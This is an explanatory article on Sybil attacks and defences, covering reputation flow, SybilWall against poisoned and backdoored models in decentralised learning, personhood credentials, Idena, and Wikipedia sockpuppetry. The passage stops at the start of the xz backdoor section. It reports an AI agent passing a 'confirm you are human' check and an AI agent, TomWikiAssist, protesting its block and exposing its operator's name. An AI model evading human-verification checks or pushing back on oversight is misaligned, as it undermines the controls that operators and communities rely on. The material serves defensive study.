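Many networks collect ratings instead of friendships and use them to calculate a reputation score for each participant. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric method of calculating these scores is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial methods that give everyone the same score. A method is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and gives no participant a special role.

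To prove this, suppose Ann has a higher score than Mallory. Mallory creates a Sybil copy of every participant and copies every rating between them, so that the network consists of two identical halves. A symmetric method must give Ann and her copy the same score, because they occupy the same position in each half. Mallory controls the copy, so she now has an identity that ranks as high as Ann.

PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is symmetric in this sense. It follows random walks that occasionally jump to a page chosen at random from the whole network. If an attacker adds 900 Sybil pages to 100 honest ones, 90% of the jumps land on Sybil pages. Alvisi and colleagues use a variant in which every jump returns to one trusted account, so an attacker gains no jumps by creating more identities.

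Cheng and Friedman showed that methods with a trusted starting point can be Sybil-proof. One such method uses maximum flow, which treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. A participant's score is the most water that could flow to them from the starting point. Suppose the starting point trusts Ann with 4 units and Ben with 3, Ann trusts Mallory with 2, and Ben trusts Mallory with 5. At most 2 units can reach Mallory through Ann and 3 through Ben, so Mallory's score is 5. Mallory can add a thousand Sybil identities that rate one another as highly as possible, but everything that reaches them must come through the same two pipes, so none of them can score more than 5.

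But each of them can score exactly 5. As Yu and colleagues point out in the SybilLimit paper, defences of this kind don't limit how many Sybil identities share the attacker's rating. If every account with a score of 5 gets a vote, Mallory has a thousand votes. A network can prevent this by calculating a single flow to all voters, so that Mallory's identities have to share 5 units. SumUp, a voting system from 2009, uses this idea. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, call the general approach Sybil tolerance, as opposed to Sybil detection. The network limits what fake accounts can do without trying to identify them.

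Maximum flow also lets participants harm others. If most of Cat's score flows through Mallory's rating of Cat, Mallory can overtake Cat by withdrawing that rating, without using any Sybil identities.

The largest drawback is political, because somebody has to choose which accounts to trust at the start, and everyone else's standing then depends on how close they are to those accounts. In a social network each user can start from their own account, but a training network that pays rewards or counts votes needs one set of scores for everybody. Whoever picks the trusted accounts becomes the kind of central authority that Douceur said often enters a system unnoticed.

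### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

Scores that start from a trusted account put newcomers at a disadvantage, because nobody has rated them yet. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) showed that some disadvantage is unavoidable wherever people can change names freely. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. A known cheat can always come back as a newcomer, so the community can punish cheating only by treating newcomers just as badly.

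Suppose a peer in a training network can gain 100 tokens by faking its work before anyone notices, and established peers earn 20 tokens more per round than new ones. If peers count as new for fewer than five rounds, faking the work and rejoining under another name is profitable. To remove that profit, the network has to give all newcomers, including honest ones, lower pay for at least five rounds. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does substantially better than making newcomers "pay their dues" in this way. OpenCLAW-Nexus, the voting design that weights votes by reputation, likewise starts new identities close to the minimum score.

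Dues discourage people from dropping a bad reputation, but an attacker can still take a hundred identities through the waiting period at the same time and build a good reputation for each. Yu and colleagues warned in the SybilGuard paper that Sybil identities can behave well at first and attack later, and that the damage may far exceed what they contributed.

Friedman and Resnick considered two ways a community could avoid having to distrust newcomers. It can charge an entry fee, which makes new names expensive but also keeps out people who can't afford it. Or it can give each person a single free pseudonym that they can't replace, but then somebody has to check that nobody receives two.

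### SybilWall

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) applies a network defence to the training of AI models. In decentralised learning, each participant trains its own copy of the model and then averages it with its direct neighbours' copies, without a central server. A Sybil attacker can link fake participants to many honest ones and send each honest participant a poisoned model.

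Their defence, SybilWall, assumes that Sybils working toward the same goal send similar models. Each participant compares its neighbours' models, added up over all rounds so far, and gives less weight to those that closely resemble another. This part comes from FoolsGold, an earlier method for training with a central server. SybilWall doesn't assume that attack edges are scarce. An attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to any honest participants, though each identity can have only a limited number of links.

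Comparing neighbours' models fails if an attacker gives each honest participant only one Sybil neighbour, because there is no second Sybil to compare it with. SybilWall therefore has participants pass on signed records of other participants' models. In each round, a participant sends each neighbour its own record and one other, usually from somebody nearby. Over time, participants can notice when a neighbour's model resembles one from elsewhere in the network. Poisoned models from further away have less effect because each round of averaging dilutes them.

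Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest participants, small image-recognition models and four standard image datasets. In one attack, the Sybils swapped the labels of two kinds of image. In the other, they planted a backdoor so that the model would give the attacker's chosen answer for any image with a small mark on it.

With an average of four attack edges per honest participant, most rival methods failed, while SybilWall and FoolsGold still worked. With one attack edge per participant, SybilWall and some rivals stopped the label-swapping attack. SybilWall was the only method consistently among the best across all the tests. Adding Sybils backfired on the attacker, because a larger number of similar models was easier to spot.

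SybilWall only slowed the backdoor attack, whose success rate kept rising throughout training. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest stopping training once the model is accurate enough, before the backdoor becomes effective. Combining SybilWall with averaging rules that discard outliers reduced the attack's success but also made the models less accurate.

SybilWall's comparison cannot catch an attacker with a single identity, because no second identity submits a similar model. An attacker with enough computing power could also train a separate model for each Sybil, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge would break their assumption that Sybils' models are similar. Adding random noise to parts of the model that hardly affect its answers might break that assumption with much less computation.

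## Credentials that prove one unique person

Friedman and Resnick's second suggestion, a single free pseudonym for each person, is the idea behind personhood credentials. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential from the issuer. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments, companies or other trusted organisations issue them, so that a website could give each person one account without learning anybody's name.

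The proposal has two requirements. First, the issuer must give each person at most one credential and periodically check that the original holder still has it. Second, nobody must be able to trace what people do with their credentials or connect their accounts on different services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

Such a credential counts people, so it doesn't stop several people from colluding as one entity. The limit of one credential per person also applies separately to each issuer, so a person can have five identities on a network that accepts credentials from five issuers. Adler and colleagues deliberately accept this weaker limit because a single worldwide issuer would have too much power.

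### Why tests of human behaviour no longer work

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs to keep out automated accounts. These are puzzles, such as distorted letters, that people could read and software couldn't. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would not stop a Sybil attack, because one person can solve any number of them. Attackers can also pay workers to solve the puzzles for a fraction of a cent each, according to Adler and colleagues. At half a cent per puzzle, getting 10,000 accounts through would cost $50.

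AI has since made human CAPTCHA solvers unnecessary. In July 2025, a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser by itself, posted screenshots of it ticking a box to confirm that it was human. Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026) write in *Human Challenge Oracle* that CAPTCHAs offer less and less protection as AI improves. Checks of a person's appearance have the same weakness. Adler and colleagues point out that AI can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that fraudsters have already used convincing fake video calls. AI can also write plausible answers to online surveys.

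Maleki and colleagues propose repeating the test, with every identity getting a new puzzle in each time window and having to answer within seconds. If one person can solve at most τ puzzles per window, an attacker who hires m people can keep at most m × τ identities active, so the attacker's cost grows in proportion to the number of identities.

The proof depends on AI's contribution being negligible, which is true only if identities are scarce. If software solves 1% of the puzzles and new identities are free, an attacker can enter a million identities and keep about 10,000 active without hiring anyone. Requiring three correct answers per window would cut that to about one, but only while software's success rate stays at 1%. Maleki and colleagues describe the gap between people and AI in solving the puzzles as an assumption, and they expect designers to keep replacing the puzzles.

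### From enrolment to a vote

Personhood credentials move the test to a single occasion, usually with some step in the physical world, and use cryptography afterwards. One common design works like this:

1. **Enrolment.** A person's phone creates a random secret, s, and shows the issuer only its hash, H(s), from which nobody can work out s.
2. **Duplicate check.** The issuer compares the person's evidence, such as an iris scan or a passport, with the records of everyone already enrolled.
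3. **Issue.** If it finds no match, the issuer adds H(s) to a public list of valid credentials.
4. **Use.** To vote in ballot A, the phone calculates a code called a nullifier, H(s, A), from the secret and the name of the ballot. It sends the nullifier with a proof that the sender knows the secret behind some entry on the list and calculated the nullifier correctly.
5. **Reuse check.** The service rejects the vote if it has already received the same nullifier.

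If Ann votes twice in ballot A, both attempts produce the same nullifier, and the service discards the second vote. In ballot B her nullifier is a different number, and nobody who sees both nullifiers can tell they belong to one person. Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking*, a guide for developers, adds that a service can't trace a nullifier back to someone's identity.

Services choose how widely a nullifier applies. A nullifier that covers a single ballot limits each person to one vote. One that covers a whole website lets the operator permanently ban someone without knowing who they are. A website could allow three accounts per person by accepting three numbered nullifiers from each credential.

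The proof in step 4 has to be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Claus Schnorr devised a simple one in the late 1980s. Suppose Ann has a secret number x and has published y = gˣ, where g is a number everyone knows and all results are remainders after division by a large prime. With numbers hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can recover x from y in a reasonable time. Ann proves that she knows x as follows:

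1. She picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The verifier replies with a random number c.
3. Ann sends z = r + cx.
4. The verifier checks that gᶻ equals t × yᶜ.

With the prime 23, g = 2 and x = 3, Ann's public number y is 8. If she picks r = 5, she sends t = 9, the remainder when 32 is divided by 23. If the verifier picks c = 4, her answer is 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, which she reduces to 6 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. Both sides of the check then equal 18.

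Someone who doesn't know x could prepare for one particular c, but not for whichever one the verifier picks, because anyone able to answer two different values of c for the same t could calculate x from the two answers. The exchange also reveals nothing about x, because anyone can produce a record that looks just like it by choosing c and z first and then calculating a t that fits. Proofs of personhood apply the same principle to a longer statement.

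If replacing the secret on a lost phone produces new nullifiers, someone can vote again by claiming to have lost their phone. To prevent this, a designer can derive the nullifier from something permanent, such as a passport number, but then anyone can trace a nullifier by trying every possible number until one produces it.

*Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* proposes deriving nullifiers from ordinary accounts, such as Google accounts. A group of servers holding secret keys helps compute each nullifier. The scheme needs several servers because a single one could try every account by itself.

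World ID, the largest system of this kind, has moved in the same direction. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the April 2026 version replaced credentials tied to one device with accounts that people can use on several devices and recover after a loss. According to World's code documentation, Docs.rs' *world-id-proof 0.8.0*, the software now computes nullifiers through a set of separate servers. In designs like this, privacy depends partly on the servers not colluding.

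### Iris scans and false matches

World ID comes from World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman and formerly called Worldcoin. A spherical device called the Orb photographs a person's irises. Software then converts the iris pattern into a string of bits, called the iris code, and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled.

World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. By July 2026 it had verified more than 18 million, about 0.2% of the world's population, according to a World Foundation announcement carried in Webull's *World Foundation Raises $52.5 Million to Expand Its World ID Infrastructure* (2026). The announcement also reports that 39 million people have "joined", but fewer than half of them have visited an Orb, and only the verified count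 is evidence of unique people. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found a similar gap in April 2025, when 12.35 million of 26.1 million World ID holders had a verified ID.

A duplicate check becomes more likely to wrongly reject a newcomer as the system grows. Let p be the false-match rate, the chance that the software wrongly matches a given pair of different people. The software compares a newcomer with all N people already enrolled, and one false match is enough for a rejection. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of a wrongful rejection is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

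| False-match rate p | 18 million enrolled | 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.8% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.18% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0018% | 0.1% |

Face recognition is far too inaccurate to check that each person enrolls only once. A good system makes one false match in 1,000 comparisons, so it would wrongly reject half of all newcomers once it had enrolled about 700 people.

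Irises vary much more. Codes from two different eyes typically differ in 40% to 50% of their bits, and the software reports a match when the difference is below a threshold. According to *Quick Primer*, an introduction to iris recognition from the University of Cambridge, a match at 30% difference has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being false, and lowering the threshold by one percentage point makes false matches far rarer.

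At a false-match rate of 1 in a billion, a system would still wrongly reject about 160,000 people while enrolling 18 million. World aims for a billion users and assesses accuracy at that scale in its white paper, which World DAO reproduces. Comparing both eyes makes false matches much rarer. If each eye has a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, and errors in the two eyes are independent, the chance that both match falsely is 1 in 10 billion.

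A stricter threshold also makes the software miss more people who are already enrolled, and each of them can get a second credential. In 2018 NIST, the US standards agency, tested programs that search a database of irises. When set to wrongly match 1 in 1,000 people who were not in the database, two of the better programs failed to recognise about 1 in 120 people who were. At that rate, someone who kept coming back would need about 120 visits on average to get a second credential. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants a thousand identities, as long as the operator notices repeated visits.

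### Passports, gatherings and vouching

Governments already distinguish between people when they issue identity documents such as passports. The chip in a modern passport holds data that the issuing state has signed. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (Cerezo Sánchez, 2019) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs about such documents to limit how many nodes one person can run on a blockchain. A proof would show that somebody has a valid passport without revealing whose it is.

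Adler and colleagues point to British Columbia's Person Credential and the European Union's planned identity wallets as related projects. A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer such wallets by around the end of 2026. But a digital identity card isn't automatically a personhood credential, since it may reveal who is using it, as Estonia's does. Documents are also imperfect proof of uniqueness, since a person with two nationalities can have two passports.

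A network can check that each member is a unique person without documents or biometrics, because nobody can be in two places at once. At a "pseudonym party", everyone in a town gathers at the same time, and each person leaves with one anonymous token. Attendees don't have to show who they are, and the tokens expire at the next party. If many towns take part, though, each has to trust that the others don't hand out extra tokens. People who can't attend because they are ill, working or caring for someone get no token.

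Existing members can also vouch for newcomers. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev et al., 2020) reviews systems that rely on such human judgments and argues that claims signed by established authorities create no new source of legitimacy. As in every trust graph, though, one careless member can admit many Sybil identities.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. In this design, an authority certifies that someone is unique, other people certify that they know that person, and zero-knowledge proofs keep both certifications private.

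### What happened on Idena

Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, aimed to give each person one vote and one reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examined its records up to May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and Nikulin and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

Idena checked uniqueness by testing all participants at the same moment. Every one to three weeks, they went online and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photos that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Most people could manage only one account in that time, though a few might have managed two or three. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots managed to create accounts during the period.

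The network also made accounts hard to sell by locking up 20% of each account's earnings. Withdrawing the locked tokens destroyed the account, and the seller, who still knew the secret key, could do this right after the sale.

Paying people to take the tests turned out to be easier. The operators who recruited them, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call puppeteers, kept control of the accounts. Some operators gave recruits modified software that hid the secret keys. One Russian operator had recruited more than 500 people by December 2020, and an Indonesian one later had over 1,400 accounts.

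Operators could make large profits. An account earned a median of $14 per test session, for about 15 minutes of work. In Indonesia, where some of the operators were based, the median wage was about $0.72 an hour. An operator paying 1,000 people at that rate would spend $180 per session and collect about $14,000. What operators actually paid is mostly unknown.

Idena first tried to warn people by putting watermarks on the test pages, with little effect. In March 2021 it let operators register their accounts as a pool. This made pools visible but also cheaper to run, because an operator with 100 accounts now needed only one node instead of 100. From June 2021 to May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while independent accounts shrank from 62% to 27%.

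Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. In every one they found signs that the operator held the members' keys, such as accounts acting at the same moment or sending all their earnings to one wallet. After combining pools that shared money, they counted 23 entities, which controlled at least 40% of accounts and about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

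The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is strong, but it is less certain how many members were exploited. Some may have knowingly handed over their keys for convenience. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer otherwise, partly from the absence of public advertising or complaints. For a network that wants one vote per person, the effect is the same whether or not members gave up control willingly.

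Voting resisted pooling better than rewards did, because a pool had only one vote however many accounts it contained. In May 2022 the large pools had 61% of accounts but 2.4% of votes, and independent accounts had 89% of votes. Operators could have withdrawn their accounts from the pools and regained those votes after three test sessions. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw no sign that anyone did so, probably because operators valued the savings from pooling more than influence.

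As happened with Idena, an attacker can control thousands of identities even when a uniqueness check limits how many each person has. The cost of an identity then depends on what the poorest or least informed participants will accept for theirs. Adler and colleagues recommend regular rechecks to counter theft and transfer, but these don't help much when the original holder is paid to turn up each time. Letting people cancel and replace a credential makes it riskier to buy one outright, much as Idena's locked tokens did, but an operator who keeps paying the holder faces less of that risk.

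### Issuers that create fake people

Everyone who accepts a credential has to trust its issuer not to invent people. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer may exploit weaknesses it knows about to produce fraudulent credentials for its own use, or may become less trustworthy over time. They suggest outside audits. Because services can't trace credentials, they also can't easily identify fake people from their activity.

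Outsiders might also register people who don't exist. According to Biometric Update, a secure chip in each Orb signs the iris codes that the Orb captures. Someone who extracted the signing key could submit random iris codes, which would pass the duplicate check because they wouldn't resemble anyone else's. World expects that determined attackers may spoof or compromise an Orb, according to its white paper as quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues.

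Having several issuers protects users from any one of them, but it makes fake identities a bigger problem for services. A network that accepts five issuers is vulnerable if even one issues credentials for people who don't exist. The network could cap the number of votes from each issuer's credentials, but this would also reduce the influence of honest people who use that issuer.

### Exclusion and privacy

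Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Iris scans could reach some of these people, but only where there are Orbs. World made its app available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). A hostile government could keep the devices out or deny credentials to dissidents. Others may also dismiss writing by people without credentials as the work of bots.

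Another objection to biometrics is that people can't replace their irises if a scan leaks. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that someone with a stolen iris scan and good enough spoofing technology might take over the victim's World ID by renewing it. World replies that it keeps the iris code and not the image, unless the user chooses otherwise, and that it has split the codes among separate organisations so that none holds a complete one.

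Several regulators have objected to how the project handles this data. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning faces and irises there, after finding the collection excessive. In December 2024 Bavaria's data protection authority ordered it to let people delete their iris data in line with EU law. World appealed, arguing that its data was anonymous. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for scans, on the grounds that payment could undermine free consent. Adler and colleagues note that some earlier restrictions elsewhere were later lifted.

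Defenders of personhood credentials argue that the alternative is likely to be worse. If AI-run accounts overwhelm websites, the websites may demand passports and record who does what. A credential that reveals only that its holder is a person would avoid that.

This is a good argument for the cryptography, but it doesn't settle what an issuer may collect at enrolment. Unlinkable credentials also don't stop websites from recognising people by their browsers or other traces, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. A reliable ban is harsh on someone who broke a rule by accident, because that person can't open another account.

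### AI agents

Personhood credentials can't count AI agents directly. Anyone can start another copy of an agent in seconds for little more than the cost of the computing it uses. It's also unclear what would make two copies distinct, since they can share a model and instructions but have different memories. To limit agents, a network therefore has to count something behind them, such as a person, a sum of money or a company.

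The first option is for a person to delegate a credential to an agent. Adler and colleagues describe a marketplace where AI assistants negotiate for their owners. Each assistant proves that it acts for a real person, and an owner who doesn't deal with harm their assistant causes loses the ability to verify assistants there. The marketplace can also use nullifiers to recognise agents with the same owner, so that one person can't pose as ten interested buyers to push up a price.

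*Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) reported that the software firms Okta and Vercel were working with World on ways to verify that a real person had approved certain actions by AI systems. In October 2026, World launched tools for banks that include verification of AI agents (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

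Requiring a person to approve each agent doesn't limit the number of agents unless the service also limits how many each person may approve. Even then, the limit works only within one service. Someone with one agent on each of fifty websites looks like fifty unrelated people, because the nullifiers are designed to differ between websites. A rented credential can be used to approve an agent as easily as to open an account. The credential also doesn't identify the owner, so a victim who wants to sue has to identify them some other way.

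Deposits don't require any information about people. If every agent has to lock up $100, running a thousand agents ties up $100,000. But the owner gets the money back after behaving well, so at 5% interest a year, locking it up for a month costs only about $417. A deposit deters misbehaviour if the network can detect the misbehaviour and take the money. Like stake, deposits don't show how many different owners the agents have.

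The third option is for the company that runs an agent to sign a statement identifying the agent and who is responsible for it. Special hardware can also certify which program a machine is running. These methods can link an agent to an accountable company or a particular machine, but one company may run agents for thousands of customers, and one customer may use several companies. Counting the companies that run agents therefore doesn't show how many people or firms control them.

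Technical standards in this area are at an early stage. Xia and colleagues found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that directly address AI and agents were final, although developers sometimes use drafts. One draft, ERC-8126, lets agents register themselves, undergo several layers of verification and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. The score may help users avoid dangerous agents, but it doesn't prevent one owner from registering a hundred well-behaved ones.

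## How Wikipedia and open-source projects handle multiple accounts

A network can let everyone in without checking who they are, then remove Sybil identities once they cause trouble. Wikipedia works this way. Anyone can register, and anyone can edit most pages without registering. Its policies expect each person to have one account, but *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) points out that no technical barrier stops people from opening more.

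Wikipedia editors call a deceptive second account a sockpuppet. Some second accounts are legitimate. For example, someone who edits articles on a dangerous political subject may use a separate account for safety.

### Investigating a suspected sockpuppet

Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page describes a process that starts with behaviour and turns to technical records only later:

1. An editor who suspects that one person is misusing several accounts opens a case, with links to edits that suggest a connection. The editor usually doesn't tell the accused.
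2. A clerk (a volunteer who manages cases) or an administrator compares how the accounts behave, such as whether they make the same unusual changes to the same obscure articles.
3. If the editor has asked for a technical check, a clerk endorses or declines the request, according to Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet cases. A "checkuser" can then look up which internet addresses the accounts used and which other accounts used those addresses.
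4. If the evidence is convincing, an administrator blocks the accounts.

Internet addresses can reveal roughly where people are, so only a few editors can see them. In April 2024 the English Wikipedia had 54 of these editors, called checkusers. Each had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the software logs every search they make. They almost never publicly connect a named account with an address.

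Several people can share an IP address and one person can use several, so investigators can only estimate how likely it is that accounts are connected. They decide many cases from the accounts' behaviour alone.

This work takes skill, and the volunteers can't keep up with it. A December 2025 copy of the case list shows a notice asking administrators to help with a backlog. Administrators had closed some cases within minutes, while others had been waiting since August.

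A block also applies to the account, not the person behind it. Administrators can have the software block the account's recent IP addresses too, but that block lasts only 24 hours after the account's latest attempt to edit.

### Temporary accounts

Until November 2025, the English Wikipedia publicly showed the internet address of anyone who edited without logging in, so any editor could notice when several suspicious changes came from the same address. The site now gives these people temporary accounts with names such as ~2025-12345-67, a system that more than a thousand other wikis had already adopted (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*).

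A temporary account depends on a cookie, a small file in the person's browser, and expires after 90 days. Someone who deletes the cookie gets a new account with their next edit. To limit abuse, the software allows at most six new temporary accounts per IP address per day, at least ten minutes apart, according to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page. Administrators and some approved editors can still see the IP addresses, which the site keeps for 90 days after each edit.

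The change protects people who might face persecution for their edits, but fewer volunteers can now spot connections between addresses. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared the 30 days before the change with the 30 days after it on four large sites, including the English Wikipedia. It found no significant change in edits, registrations or total blocks, though address blocks fell as a share of all blocks. This is good evidence that the change caused no immediate surge in abuse. The results are of little use for estimating undetected sockpuppets, which don't appear in block counts.

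### Rights that accounts earn

A new account can do little damage that others can't quickly repair. More powerful tools require a longer record, as Wikipedia's user access levels page sets out:

| Level | Requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | 4 days and 10 edits | creating articles, renaming pages, editing lightly protected pages |
| Extended confirmed | 30 days and 500 edits | editing pages with stronger protection, often on disputed subjects |
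| Administrator | public discussion of the candidate's record | blocking accounts, deleting and protecting pages |
| Checkuser | approval by the elected Arbitration Committee | seeing the addresses behind accounts |

The two automatic levels make newcomers earn trust, which Friedman and Resnick thought necessary wherever people can easily get new names. Wikipedia normally allows six new registered accounts per IP address per day, so someone with one address could open 100 in 17 days and have them all autoconfirmed four days later, after making 1,000 edits in total. Getting all 100 to the next level would take 50,000 edits. Administrators can also take that level away from someone who reached it through trivial edits.

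Software can make 50,000 edits, so edit counts alone don't stop a determined attacker. But the edits are public, so if a hundred accounts build up records in the same way, investigators can compare them. At the two highest levels, people examine each candidate individually, so an attacker would have to fool them once for every account.

### Arguments instead of votes

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, editors are supposed to settle disputes by the quality of the arguments, not by "a simple counted majority". If one editor shows that reliable sources support a paragraph, it should stay even if nine accounts want to delete it because they dislike it. The result should be the same whether those accounts belong to nine people or to one person with eight sockpuppets.

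When an argument about a Wikipedia article ends without agreement, the earlier version usually stays, so an attacker can't force a change through just by creating a deadlock. But an attacker who likes the existing text can protect it by keeping the disagreement going. Wikipedia's policy makes an exception for disputed claims about living people, which editors often remove when they can't agree.

In debates over deleting an article, an administrator judges the arguments and also considers each participant's editing history. Wikipedia's guide to deletion warns that editors may view comments by new users with suspicion, because people often use sockpuppets or recruit friends to sway these debates, and honest newcomers face the same suspicion.

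Sockpuppets can still mislead the judge by making a weak argument look widely shared. *An Army of Me* (2017), a study of online discussion sites, found that most sockpuppet pairs stayed neutral toward each other, but in 30% one account supported the other, and in 10% one attacked the other. An operator can also use a fake opponent to argue badly for the other side.

### The Orangemoody network

In 2015 Wikipedia's editors blocked 381 accounts that had been running a protection racket. They named the network Orangemoody after the first account they identified. *Massive paid editing network unearthed on the English Wikipedia* (2015), an article in the volunteers' newspaper, The Signpost, explains how the racket worked.

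The operators searched for draft articles that reviewers had rejected, often for reading like advertisements for a business. They improved a draft, contacted the business and offered to publish the article for a fee. "Helper" accounts, which had made useless edits until they became autoconfirmed, then moved the draft into the encyclopedia. Other helpers marked it as reviewed so that volunteers checking new pages would skip it.

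The operators later asked for more money, $30 a month in confirmed cases, to protect the article from vandalism and deletion. Some of their own accounts had successfully asked for articles to be deleted, perhaps to frighten clients into paying.

Earned rights helped the attackers because each helper account needed only a few days and a handful of edits to become autoconfirmed, which then allowed it to mark new pages as reviewed. Since November 2016, editors have had to apply for that right, and 817 had it in April 2024.

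Investigators found the network because victims complained by email, in deletion debates and to individual administrators. Risker, an editor involved in the investigation, told The Signpost that the checkuser tools usually work well but are inefficient when many accounts each use several IP addresses. The newspaper thought the operators might have escaped notice if they had been less greedy.

Administrators deleted 254 articles in the Orangemoody case by The Signpost's count, or 210 according to The Next Web in *Wikipedia* (2015). Nobody caught the operators. Two years earlier, Wikipedia had blocked more than 250 accounts connected to the consulting firm Wiki-PR, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, responded by requiring paid editors to disclose who pays them. That rule didn't deter the Orangemoody operators, who were already hiding.

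### How well software finds sockpuppets

In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) tried to recognise a sockpuppet's operator from edit summaries, the short notes editors write to describe their changes. They collected 23,610 past investigations and kept the 13,549 that had enough text.

They first trained their program on about 12,200 cases to adapt quickly to a new person's style. In each of 1,355 further cases, the program was trained on edits from the group's most active account and then classified other edits by whether they came from the same group. This imitates a real investigation, in which the software would start with one suspect.

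The program classified 77.5% of edits correctly. Labeling every edit "not a sockpuppet" would have been correct 65.6% of the time. Of the edits the program flagged, 69% came from sockpuppets, and it found 71% of the sockpuppets' edits. Two earlier programs had higher reported scores on a measure that combines those two rates (73 and 82 out of 100, compared with 67), but their task was easier because they could learn from several of the operator's accounts.

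Such a program would be wrong about far more of the edits it flagged if it searched the whole site. About a third of the edits in the test came from sockpuppets, and the published rates imply that the program wrongly flagged roughly one honest edit in six. If only one edit in 100 came from a sockpuppet, about 96% of the edits it flagged would be honest. Combining evidence from many edits by the same account should help, but the program works poorly on people who leave their edit summaries blank or write only conventional ones.

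The test also relied on cases that Wikipedia's volunteers had confirmed, so it can't show whether software would find the sockpuppets that people miss. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their program can't replace human investigators, though it could suggest accounts for them to examine. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) proposes looking instead for accounts whose edits are extremely similar in meaning, and also recommends that people make the final decision.

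### AI-written edits and AI editors

Language models make comparisons of writing style less reliable because an operator can have each account's text rewritten in a different style. They also make it easy to produce hundreds of plausible edits and so earn the rights that accounts receive automatically for editing. Most published evidence is about how much AI text is on Wikipedia, and much less is known about how many sockpuppet operators use it.

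*"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles* (Bayer, 2024) describes a study of 2,909 articles created in August 2024. Detection tools flagged as many as 5% of them as containing significant AI-written text. The researchers had set the tools to wrongly flag no more than 1% of older articles, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the result.

In March 2026, the English Wikipedia banned using language models to write or rewrite articles after editors backed the rule 40 to 2, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. The Signpost (2026) reported that one of editors' main frustrations was cleaning up AI text, including undeclared AI text.

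In the same month, an AI agent edited Wikipedia under the account name TomWikiAssist. It had written articles on subjects including Constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow written principles. After editors blocked it, the agent posted complaints on a blog, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. It had admitted to being an AI and volunteered its operator's full name.

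According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, that created another problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' real identities and nobody could be sure that the name was correct. On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, which was making AI-written changes to a range of articles. Neither case is evidence of a Sybil attack, but someone who can run one such account can run fifty, and most of them need not disclose that they are AI agents.

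Detection software can help here too. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Edu, an organisation that runs Wikipedia writing programmes, now checks its participants' edits for AI text almost immediately. But Wiki Edu can also talk to its participants and change its guidance. When it proposed deleting several articles with invented content, other volunteers removed the deletion notices.

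### The xz Utils backdoor

Anyone can read an open-source program's code and propose changes, but only a few maintainers can accept them. An attacker who becomes a maintainer can accept changes without winning any votes. An attacker became a maintainer of xz Utils, a data-compression tool that most versions of the Linux operating system include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and without pay.

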